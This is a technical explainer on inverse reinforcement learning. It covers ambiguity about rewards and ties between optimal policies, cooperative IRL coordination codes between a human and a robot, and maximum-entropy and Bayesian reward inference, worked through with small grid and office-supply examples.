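# Multiple Optimal Policies in Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Cooperative Teaching

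## What can be non-unique when a machine learns from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each step of a task, and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts from observed behaviour, which is assumed to be optimal or nearly so, and looks for a reward that would explain it. IRL is useful because nobody can write down the exact weight a careful driver gives to every stop sign, pavement and pedestrian, but recordings of careful drivers are easier to get. A machine that has the reward can also plan for roads the recordings don't cover.

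The reward and the optimal behaviour are often not unique. Several rewards may explain the same behaviour, several behaviours may be equally good under the same reward, and when a person and a robot act together, several joint plans may be equally good. These cases are easy to confuse because they all look like a shortage of data, but more data resolves only some of them.

### A walker with two routes

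The standard model of the task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ.

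A walker starts in the bottom-left square of a two-by-two grid, and her walk ends when she reaches the goal at the top right. Each move takes her to a neighbouring square and earns a reward of −1. The example omits discounting, which would make no difference here. She can go north first, through the top-left square N, or east first, through the bottom-right square E. Both routes take two steps and earn −2, and no route earns more.

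Q(s, a) is the total she collects if she takes action a in state s and does as well as possible afterwards. The optimal set in a state contains all the actions with the highest Q, and a tie is an optimal set with more than one member. At the start, north and east both have a Q of −2, and the optimal set contains both. A policy is optimal if it always chooses from the optimal sets. So "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, as is every policy that goes north with some probability p and east otherwise. A tie-breaking rule picks among them, and it can be a coin flip, a habit, or the order in which a programmer listed the actions.

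### Rewards, policies and policy pairs

Suppose a learner watches ten of her walks, and she goes north every time. The records of her states and actions are her demonstrations. Let r(N) and r(E) be the rewards for stepping onto the two middle squares, and suppose every step has a negative reward. Then "always north" is optimal exactly when r(N) is at least as high as r(E). This condition holds if both rewards are −1, if both are −2, or if r(N) is −1 and r(E) is −4. Jordan Alexander gives the extreme case in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), where a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so can explain any behaviour.

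Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for every algorithm they proposed. To address it, they used a heuristic that prefers, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. For a walker who always goes north, the heuristic favours the explanation that involves a bog, even if there is no bog.

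How much a demonstration narrows the set of possible rewards depends on the path it takes. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the set of rewards under which a policy is optimal as an intersection of half-spaces, with one linear inequality for each comparison between an optimal action and another action. Their example was a grid of six squares, one of them grey. A demonstration that went round the grey square showed that grey was no better than white, but the two could still have been equally good. A demonstration starting in the top-right corner would have ruled that out and narrowed the rewards as much as the whole policy does.

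Their inequalities also let a learner identify a tie if it sees both choices. If the walker sometimes goes north and sometimes east, the learner gets r(N) ≥ r(E) from one walk and r(E) ≥ r(N) from another, so the two must be equal. The walks can come from the same walker or from different ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) covers several optimal experts for the same task, where each expert's policy adds its own constraints.

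If the learner is told that the reward is −1 per step, it knows what the walker wants but still can't predict her first step. This gap differs from the one above because here a single reward has many optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) that the optimal Q-function is unique even where the optimal policy is not. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), regard this case as fairly benign. The optimal policies form a convex set (any mixture of two optimal policies is also optimal), so they consider it natural to assume that an optimal agent takes all its optimal actions with equal probability. This is still an assumption about the walker, and her reward doesn't support it.

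The remaining case involves two parties. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models learning from a person as a game, also called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. A policy pair consists of one policy for each party, and it is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

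Put the walker into a game like that. At the end of her walk she wants either tea or coffee, each with probability one half. A robot watches her walk and then fetches one drink. She can't speak to it. The right drink earns 1 and the wrong one 0, and the cost of the walk is the same on both routes, so it drops out. Because the routes tie, she can use them as a free signal: north for tea, east for coffee. Or she can do it the other way about. The expected rewards are these:

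| | Robot fetches tea after north, coffee after east | Robot fetches coffee after north, tea after east |
|---|---|---|
| Walker goes north for tea, east for coffee | 1 | 0 |
| Walker goes north for coffee, east for tea | 0 | 1 |
| Walker picks her route by coin toss | ½ | ½ |

Two policy pairs earn the full 1. In both, each party plays a best response, which is a policy that earns the most when the other party's policy stays fixed. But two policies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair. If the walker tosses a coin and the robot always fetches tea, neither can do better by changing alone, yet they earn ½.

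### When a tie costs something

An agent acting alone can choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. If going north and going east each carry a penalty of 2, it loses nothing by picking either one.

Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the application. A robot that only has to walk the same grid as its demonstrator needs a reward with the right optimal policies, and that reward can be wrong about everything else, including the scale of the costs. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability (they call such a policy maximally supportive), then any reward that fits her policy has exactly the same optimal policies as her true reward. A demonstrator who chooses equally among tied optimal actions would meet this condition. So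 would the Boltzmann model of a noisy chooser, in which an action's probability rises with its value, at least in how it treats ties.

However, a walker who always goes north may be breaking a tie by habit or may really dislike E, and her walks on this grid look the same either way. A learner who assumes that she takes every optimal action now and then will conclude that E is worse. If she was only following a habit, the learner is wrong, but the robot still goes north and gets a total reward of −2, the best possible. The opposite mistake reduces the robot's reward. Suppose E really is a bog with reward −4, but the learner settles on equal rewards for both squares, which fit the walks just as well. A robot that splits its ties evenly then steps into the bog on half its walks and loses 3 each time, an average loss of 1.5 per walk.

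The first of these mistakes stops being free when the robot takes the reward somewhere new. Suppose building work lengthens the north route to four steps and leaves the east route at two. The walker, who never minded E, would now go east and pay 2. The robot believes that E costs 4, reckons the east route at 5 and the north route at 4, and goes north. It pays 4 where 2 would have done. (A learner that had seen her go east even once, and took her to be optimal, would have ruled out the bog.)

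Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result about new environments. A slippery action that lands on N or E with equal chance illustrates the idea. Rewards of 0 for both landings have the same average as rewards of +10 for one and −10 for the other, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. In an environment where the action always lands on E, the two rewards differ by 10. The theorem generalises this to any choice of values for the actions whose effects differ between the old environment and the new one. Some reward takes those values in the new environment while giving the same expected reward as the true one for every action in the old. If the effects differ in enough places, the demonstrations guarantee nothing in the new environment. The result relies on rewards that depend on where a step lands, and it is weaker for simpler rewards.

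More demonstrations on the same grid won't resolve this ambiguity, but demonstrations on a different grid may. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), studied demonstrators whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, so that the frequency of each action gives information about its value. With such demonstrators, demonstrations of the same reward under two distinct discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolve the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on such results with algorithms that choose which environments to request, in order to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows why the choice of environment matters, using two gridworlds with the same reward features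 but different layouts. A reward taught in the first works in both, while teaching only in the second leaves ambiguity that can cause failures in the first, even with unlimited idealised feedback.

When two parties must coordinate, a tie between optimal policies can lower their payoff even if the environment stays the same and both know the payoffs. In the drinks example, suppose the walker and the robot each choose a code privately by coin toss. Their codes match half the time, earning the pair 1, and otherwise the robot fetches the wrong drink after every walk, earning them 0. The average is ½, which the robot could earn by fetching a drink at random, so the signal adds nothing even though each party follows its half of an optimal policy pair.

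The two parties can't settle on a code by thinking harder about the payoffs, because the two codes differ only in that their labels are swapped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that having several optimal policy pairs creates a coordination problem, since two independent parties must arrive at the same pair. They left this problem to future work.

The learner might settle the choice by assuming a tie-breaking rule and accepting the consequences when the assumption is wrong. A teacher might settle it by choosing demonstrations that work whatever the learner assumes, or a designer might build a rule into the robot before it meets anyone. The two parties might also develop a convention, a shared expectation about which policy pair they will play, over many rounds of tea and coffee. A learner seems able to handle the walker's choice between two equally short routes alone, at least while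 it stays on the old grid, but it seems to need help with the drinks code. Multiple optimal policies therefore raise two questions for IRL and cooperative teaching, namely which choices a learner can handle alone and how much reward is lost when nobody settles the choice.

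## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016: the choice between optimal policy pairs is deferred

The walker and the robot that fetches her drink are playing a small version of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016. The full game is a Markov decision process with two parties, in which the next state and the reward depend on both parties' actions. The reward also depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Both parties know the probability distribution θ is drawn from, but only the human sees the value of θ. Both parties see every state and each other's actions. In the drinks game, θ has only two values, tea and coffee.

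The game contains no separate reward for teaching or learning. The human teaches because a robot that knows θ gets more reward for both of them, and the robot learns from her actions for the same reason. A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper found it strange that the human should know a probability distribution over her own preferences, and suggested treating the distribution as the robot's prior belief. That reading leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the human still has to know the robot's prior to predict what it will conclude from her actions.

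### One planner for two parties

Finding the best policy pair is usually much harder than finding the best policy for one agent, because each party has to plan around what the other might know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their game is easier than most because θ is the only thing one party knows and the other doesn't. They turned the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state. The agent plans using a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in.

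The single agent is an imaginary coordinator. Before the human learns θ, the coordinator gives her a decision rule that lists an action for every possible θ. She then looks at θ and follows the rule. The coordinator sees her action but not θ, updates its belief, and chooses an action for the robot. In the drinks game, it might tell her to go north for tea and east for coffee. If she goes north, it concludes that she wants tea and sends the robot to fetch it.

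The coordinator's hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θ values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every policy pair in the game has a matching coordinator policy that earns the same reward, so the best coordinator policy gives an optimal pair. They also showed that an optimal pair exists in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's depend only on these and θ itself, so neither has to remember the whole history.

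However, the robot's belief depends on which rule the human is following. After the human walks north, the robot is certain that the human wants tea under one rule and coffee under the other. A planning program that finds two equally good rules will return one of them, perhaps the one it checked first. This is harmless when the same run produces both the human's rule and the robot's interpretation. But if the human's adviser and the robot's designer each run their own copy of the program, and the copies list the rules in a different order, the human ends up following one rule while the robot assumes the other.

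One reviewer thought the proof was wrong or unclear where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the robot can simulate the coordinator. The reviewer objected that the coordinator's actions include a rule for the human. The robot can't carry out that rule, but it only needs to know it in order to interpret the human's actions.

### What the 2016 paper leaves open

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defer the coordination problem in a footnote, where they identify it as the type Craig Boutilier described in 1999. They also distinguish computing an optimal policy pair from "solving" the game. An optimal pair is the best the two parties can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ. A real robot has no guarantee of such coordination, so it must also deal with uncertainty about which policy the human is following.

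"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" returns to the issue in its closing remarks. The coordinator assumes that somebody can program both parties to follow a joint plan. The paper describes this as probably infeasible when one party is a person, but suggests that the calculation might help to train people as better teachers. It leaves to future research how two independent parties arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

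The footnote covers less than the closing remarks because it concerns only policy pairs tied for the highest reward. Two parties who keep adjusting to each other can also get stuck at a pair that earns less. A reviewer who wanted more discussion of the footnote pointed out that two-player games can have several Nash equilibria (pairs of policies that are best responses to each other) with different values. The human and the robot share one reward, so they never disagree about which equilibrium is better, but they may still fail to reach the better one.

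### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human who needs office supplies. She acts first and can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot watches her and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot makes 100 items in total if it makes both kinds, but only 90 if it makes one kind.

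The robot never observes the human's behaviour again, so its best action is the one that suits the average of the θ values it still considers possible. For example, if the human made two staples for every θ below 1/3, a robot that saw two staples would act as though θ were 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this rule holds for all games in which the human demonstrates during a learning phase and the robot then acts alone.

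Suppose first that she gives an expert demonstration, meaning that she maximises her own immediate reward and ignores what the robot will learn. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. After seeing two staples, the robot knows only that θ is below 0.5, so the average value of θ is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips.

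At exactly θ = 0.5, every item is worth one half, and the expert's three actions each earn a reward of 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stipulate that the expert then makes one of each item. This stipulation determines what the robot infers from the mixed action, even though θ has zero probability of being exactly 0.5. The expert makes one of each at no other value of θ, so a robot that sees this action concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. That is worth 50, whereas 90 of either item would be worth 45.

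If the expert made two staples at θ = 0.5 instead, she would never make one of each, so a best-responding robot could respond to one of each in any way. It might make 90 staples, and then the human could not ask for 50 of each. The improvement that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then derive therefore depends on how they broke the tie at θ = 0.5.

Now suppose that the human knows how the robot will respond. Two staples from her lead to 90 more, which gives a total of 92(1 − θ). Two paperclips lead to a total of 92θ. One of each leads to 51 of each, which is worth 51 whatever θ is. She prefers staples to the mixture when

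92(1 − θ) > 51, that is, θ < 41/92 ≈ 0.446,

and paperclips to the mixture when

92θ > 51, that is, θ > 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

Between these thresholds she makes one of each. At θ = 0.49, an expert would make two staples, and the pair would earn 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 of her own reward, but the robot's share rises from 45.9 to 50. The expert demonstration is therefore not her best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a theorem that there are games in which a human who takes the robot's learning into account should stop behaving like an expert. The robot doesn't have to change its own policy when she does, because the average θ after one of each is still 0.5 and its best response is still to make 50 of each.

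A reviewer asked whether this result came from giving the human and the robot different abilities. In the office game it does. A robot limited to the human's three options would copy her, giving total rewards of 4(1 − θ), 2 or 4θ, and the expert demonstration would already be optimal. Expert demonstration is also optimal whenever each party acts once, both have the same options, and rewards are linear in θ. The values of θ for which an option is best then form a convex set (here, an interval), so the option is also best for the average of those values, and a robot that copies an expert does as well as if it knew θ. In longer tasks a demonstration may show only part of what the human cares about, and teaching can then help even if both parties have the same abilities.

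Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't give average values for the office game, but integrating the payoffs over θ produces them. The expert and her best-responding robot earn

2 ∫ 92θ dθ from 0.5 to 1 = 92 × 0.75 = 69.

With the two new thresholds, the average rises to 92 − 2091/92 ≈ 69.27. The gain of about 0.27 is small because only 11% of the possible values of θ lie between the thresholds, and even at θ = 0.5 the gain is only 5.

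In both of these pairs, the robot makes more of whatever the human made, which is the natural code. The robot could also swap the signals for the extreme actions, so that two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". A human who knows this makes two paperclips when she strongly prefers staples, which gives a total of 2θ + 90(1 − θ). Her thresholds move to 39/88 and 49/88, and the robot's responses are still optimal given what her actions now reveal, so the swapped code is also an equilibrium.

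| Human | Robot | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | Natural code | 69.0 |
| Natural code, adjusted thresholds | Natural code | 69.3 |
| Swapped code, adjusted thresholds | Swapped code | 68.3 |
| Natural code, adjusted thresholds | Swapped code | 24.8 |

The pair earns about 1 point less with the swapped code than with the natural one, because the human spends her own turn making items she doesn't want. If only one of them switches codes, the pair loses far more. This mismatch is even worse than not communicating. If the robot ignored the demonstration and always made 50 of each item, and the human made whatever she liked best, the pair would earn 51.5 points on average.

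Only the natural code reaches 69.3, so the office game has no tie between optimal pairs like the one in the footnote. The game also gives both parties an obvious place to start. An expert who likes staples makes staples, and a robot that at first reads her actions literally starts with the natural code. If she then adjusts her thresholds, they have reached the optimal pair. If they had started with the swapped code, the same alternating best responses would have kept them there.

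### Two buttons

The obvious starting point disappears if the human's signal doesn't reduce her reward. The following variant of the office game isn't in the 2016 paper, but it gives the robot the same options. The human wants only paperclips or only staples, with equal probability, and the other item is worth nothing to her. Instead of making anything herself, she presses a left or right button. The robot sees which button she pressed, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

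In one optimal code, the human presses left for paperclips and right for staples, and the other code is the reverse. Both earn 90. If the human and the robot each choose a code by independent coin toss, they earn 90 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 45. A robot that ignores the button and makes 50 of each item always earns 50, because 50 of the items are the kind the human wants. So a human and a robot who each follow an optimal code without coordinating on which one do worse on average than a pair that doesn't communicate.

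The robot can act on a code without being sure that the human uses it. If it believes with probability p that the human uses a particular code, following that code earns 90p on average, which is more than 50 when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. A weak habit among users could therefore be enough. Suppose 60% of people press left for paperclips. A robot that always assumes they do earns 54 on average. A robot that picks its code at random, assuming "left for paperclips" 60% of the time, would match the human's code only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and earn 46.8 on average. The robot should therefore always follow the majority's code.

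Expert demonstrations can't supply the missing habit, because a human who looks only at her immediate reward is indifferent between the buttons whatever she wants. Nothing about the task makes "left" a more natural request for paperclips. If she presses at random and the robot always makes 50 of each, they stay at 50, for the same reason that the coin-tossing walker and the robot that always fetches tea stay at ½. This can't happen in the office game, because a human whose demonstration the robot ignores will still make the items she prefers, which reveals something about θ. People might escape the deadlock by reasoning about each other's reasoning, an approach that *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) applies to robots.

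The deadlock also limits what a proof of convergence can show. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence* considers a robot that uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acting as if it were true. If the human also becomes optimal in the long run, the probability that both play close to a best response approaches 1. In the button game, they could meet this condition even if they settled at 50 when 90 was available.

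Playing the button game repeatedly helps if the robot sees the reward and the human keeps to one code, but the robot has to take a risk to learn that code. If it makes 50 of each item, it earns 50 whichever item she wanted, so it learns nothing about the code from the reward. If it guesses a code for one round, it earns only 45 on average, but it learns from the result (90 or 0) which code she uses. From then on it can earn 90 a round.

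Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games of this kind in general in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Stuart Russell co-authored both this paper and the 2016 one. The human sees a new θ in every round, and the robot sees only her action and then the reward. They identify two main obstacles. The human and the robot have to find a good pair of policies while learning separately, and there can be very many pairs to choose from. The button game has only 36 (4 rules for the human times 9 for the robot), but the number grows exponentially with the number of possible θs and human actions.

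In their solution, the human's algorithm computes a good policy pair for both parties, plays the human's half and rarely changes it. The robot's algorithm learns from the rewards and adapts when the human's policy changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee that the human and robot's average reward will eventually reach at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that of the best fixed policy pair in hindsight. In the button game, this is about 57 a round, above the 50 from ignoring the buttons but far below the best pair's 90. The guarantee holds in the worst case for all such games, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

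They also measured the benefit of prior agreement. If both parties start with the same table for translating sequences of human actions into robot policies, the shortfall from the guaranteed level grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds T. Without the table, their bound on the shortfall grows roughly with T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 100 and 1,000. Prior agreement therefore isn't necessary for the 63% guarantee, but it lets the pair approach the guaranteed level faster. The assumption that the human will follow her half of the algorithm is probably harder to satisfy in practice.

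### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a simulation to test their argument about expert demonstrations. In it, a robot learned which parts of a grid were valuable. The simulated human steered for the first half of each run while the robot observed, and the robot steered for the second half. Both could move in the same four directions, so a difference in abilities couldn't explain the advantage of teaching here, although it did in the office game.

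The reward on the grid was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a location that both parties knew. Only the human knew the weights, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 sets of weights for each number of features, with every weight between −1 and 1. For each set, they compared an expert demonstration with an instructive one, in which the human took the robot's learning method into account.

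The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole paths. It assumes that the human takes a path with probability proportional to exp(λ × the reward of the path), where λ is the rationality parameter, and it looks for weights that would produce the feature totals it has observed. An instructive human can exploit this. She first works out the average feature totals φ_θ that the robot would expect from someone with her true weights θ. She then looks for a single path τ, with feature totals φ(τ), that makes the following as large as possible:

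φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is her reward along the path, and the second is a penalty for showing the robot misleading totals. η sets how much reward she will give up to teach, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose it by cross-validation before the game began. In their illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, while the instructive human visits both high-reward areas, which gives the robot a much better estimate of the grid's rewards.

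Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot would have collected if it had known θ minus the reward it did collect. They also measured how far the inferred weights were from the true ones, and how much the path probabilities under the two sets of weights differed (the KL divergence). Lower values are better on all three measures.

| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
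|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared error in the weights | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 3 features, instructive demonstrations almost eliminated the regret. With 10, they cut it by nearly three quarters, even though the robot's estimate of the weights was only slightly better. This is possible because some errors in the weights make little difference to where the robot should go. A single path can show the robot which areas are worth visiting, even though it gives little information about the ten weights.

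A reviewer suspected that the expert did badly because it gave only one demonstration. That seems plausible for an expert who walks to the best spot and stops, although several demonstrations from the same starting point might all look alike. Another reviewer wanted evidence from real data. The simulated human knew the robot's algorithm and could optimise against it, which would be hard for a person. In their survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) suggest that people may find it easier to perform more complicated robotic tasks nearly optimally than to teach them optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

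Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixed the robot's method in advance and let only the human adapt to it, so the experiment doesn't test whether two parties can agree on a code. They also varied λ, which shows how the robot's assumptions limit what a human can teach it. At λ = 0, the robot expects purely random behaviour, so it learns nothing from a demonstration. When λ is very large, it expects almost perfectly optimal behaviour. Many different weights have the same optimal path, so the human then can't show the robot which of those weights are hers.

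Regret was lowest in between, when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. Such a robot allows for a detour past a second valuable area and considers it more likely if the area is worth a lot, so the human can use the detour to show that the area is valuable. The instructive human in the simulation chose every detour on purpose, so the robot's model was wrong about why she strayed from the best path. The robot still learned more from her than it would have by assuming that she never strayed.

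## Learners that assume how the demonstrator chooses among equally good actions

The robot in the navigation experiment needed a rule for how people choose paths before it could learn from the human's path. Every learner that reasons with probabilities needs such a rule, and the rule has to cover ties. If the walker's two routes are equally good, the learner must still assign a probability to her going north. That probability is usually one half, a value that maximum-entropy IRL derives from a general principle.

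### Equal rewards, equal probabilities

Maximum-entropy IRL builds on a method for performing as well as an expert without identifying her exact reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as steps taken or bogs crossed. A path ζ with feature totals f_ζ then has reward θᵀf_ζ, where θ is the vector of weights. A learner that matches the expert's average feature totals therefore earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

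Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many policies pass this test. Suppose the number of steps is the only feature, and the walker can also take a four-step detour. If she averages 2.2 steps a walk, she must take the detour 10% of the time, and the learner must do the same. But the learner can split the other 90% between the north and east routes in any way, because both take two steps.

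Ziebart and colleagues choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice favours no path more than the averages require. To find it, attach a multiplier to each constraint and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θᵀf_ζ + μ = 0

Here θ contains the multipliers for the feature averages, and μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The solution is

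P(ζ) = exp(θᵀf_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θᵀf_ζ) over all paths. The multipliers now act as reward weights, and the result is the Boltzmann model applied to whole paths. Two paths with the same reward have the same exponent, so they are equally likely. In the example, north and east get 45% each and the detour gets 10%. The detour is 4.5 times less likely for two extra steps, so each step has a weight of −ln(4.5)/2, or about −0.75. The data can't show whether a step costs 1 and the rationality parameter λ is 0.75, or a step costs half as much and λ is twice as high.

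With only the original two routes, the noise level affects the model's predictions when one route is better, but not when the two are equally good. The table shows the predicted probability that the walker goes north.

| | λ = 0.1 (very noisy) | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes cost 2 | 50% | 50% |
| E is a bog, so the east route costs 5 | 57% | 95% |

Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights by maximising the probability of the observed paths. The gradient of the log-probability is the observed average feature totals minus the totals expected under the model, so the two match at the maximum. Listing every path would take too long, so their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, summing the exponentiated rewards of all continuations, and converts these sums into action probabilities. It then works forwards to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the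 expected feature totals.

The even split is the model's default, and data can override it only if the features distinguish the two routes. If steps are the only feature, the model predicts 50% north even after a hundred northward walks. If N and E have their own features and a walker goes north seven times out of ten out of habit, the learner infers that the north route is worth ln(7/3), or about 0.85, more to her (with λ = 1). If she goes north every time, no finite weights match her behaviour, because a larger penalty on E always fits slightly better. The learner then needs something else to limit the penalty. The optimisation method that Ziebart and colleagues used does this as a side effect, because it discourages large weights.

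### Routes or turnings

A rule that gives equally good options equal probability can treat either whole paths or single actions as the options. The maximum-entropy rule assigns probabilities to whole paths. An alternative rule applies the Boltzmann model to one action at a time, making each action's probability proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the action's value if the best possible behaviour follows. In the walker's grid, the two rules agree if she never turns back, because she then makes only one choice.

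Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. At A, the traveller can take path 3 or go to a junction where paths 1 and 2 separate. The path rule gives each path a probability of one third. The action rule splits the probability equally at A and again at the junction, so path 3 gets 50% and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. The action rule also gives the same paths different probabilities on the return trip from B to A.

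The action rule can make a worse path the most likely. If path 3 has a total reward 0.5 lower than the others and λ is 1, the action rule gives path 3 a probability of 38% and the others 31% each. The path rule gives path 3 23% and the others 38% each.

A learner that assumes the wrong rule can infer preferences that the demonstrator doesn't have. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between the three paths but chooses one turning at a time, so she takes path 3 50% of the time and each of the others 25% of the time. A learner using the path rule will conclude that path 3 is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more to her than either of the others, and it will become more confident of this as it sees more data.

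Ziebart and colleagues compared the rules on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They learned weights for these features from a fifth of the usable trips and tested the predictions on the remaining 7,403, given each trip's start and destination.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
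|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action rule, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action rule, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Path rule (maximum entropy) | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The path rule did best, but it beat the better version of the action rule by only about one to two percentage points. It also assigned higher probability to the routes that drivers took, with an average log-probability of −6.85 against −7.91. This supports the path rule as a predictor of taxi routes, but it is weaker evidence about ties, since real routes are rarely exactly equally good. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues compared each route only with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives, and the choice of that set affects every probability in the model.

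### Choosing one reward or keeping several

Margin methods search for a reward under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. The heuristic in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which favoured the bog, is one example. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that it needs a bound on the rewards, because the gap between the chosen action and the others can otherwise grow without limit. The slides also add an optional penalty on the total size of the rewards, for cases where the designer wants most of them to be zero.

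These settings can matter more than the data. Suppose the walker always goes north, and the learner limits the rewards for N and E to between −5 and 0. It maximises r(N) − r(E) minus a penalty of c times the sum of the two rewards' absolute values. If c is below 1, the learner sets r(N) to 0 and r(E) to −5, the worst bog allowed. If c is above 1, it sets both rewards to 0 and infers no bog from the same walks.

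If a walker uses both the north and east routes, no reward can make each clearly better than the other, so the largest possible gap is zero. Ziebart and colleagues criticise maximum-margin planning, a 2006 method, for working poorly when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than everything else. They had imperfect demonstrators in mind, but a perfect demonstrator who alternates between tied routes causes the same problem.

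Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward and uses the action rule to update it after each demonstration. Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that E is harmless or that it is a bog with reward −4. Ten northward walks have a probability of about 0.001 if E is harmless and the walker splits ties evenly. If E is a bog, their probability is 0.62 at λ = 1, so the odds in favour of the bog rise to about 630 to 1. At λ = 0.1 the odds are only 4 to 1, because a very noisy walker would often have stepped into the bog anyway.

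Keeping both hypotheses helps after the building work on the north route because the robot can weigh the risks, which a method that keeps only one reward can't do. Avoiding E then raises the robot's total reward by 1 if E is a bog and lowers it by 2 if it isn't, so the robot should avoid E only if the probability of a bog is above 2/3. At λ = 1, that probability is 66% after one northward walk, so the robot still goes east, and 78% after two, so it goes north.

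But this learner still mistakes a habit for a dislike, because none of its hypotheses describes a walker who always goes north although E is harmless. If the learner adds that hypothesis and starts with equal probability on all three, then after ten northward walks it assigns 62% to the habit and 38% to the bog. The robot then takes the shorter east route, which is right if the walker never minded E and costs it an extra 1 if she did. At very high λ, ten northward walks are almost certain under both the habit and the bog, so the learner has to rely on its initial probabilities to choose between them.

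### What each rule lets a learner recover

Noisy behaviour can tell a learner more about the reward than perfect behaviour does. If the walker always chooses optimally, she goes north whether E costs an extra 1 or an extra 100. A Boltzmann walker with λ = 1 goes north 73% of the time if the extra cost is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. With enough walks, the learner can calculate the gap:

Q(north) − Q(east) = (1/λ) × ln(P(north) / P(east))

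This calculation works only if the learner knows λ. If it assumes 0.1 when the true value is 1, it will estimate the gap at 30 instead of 3.

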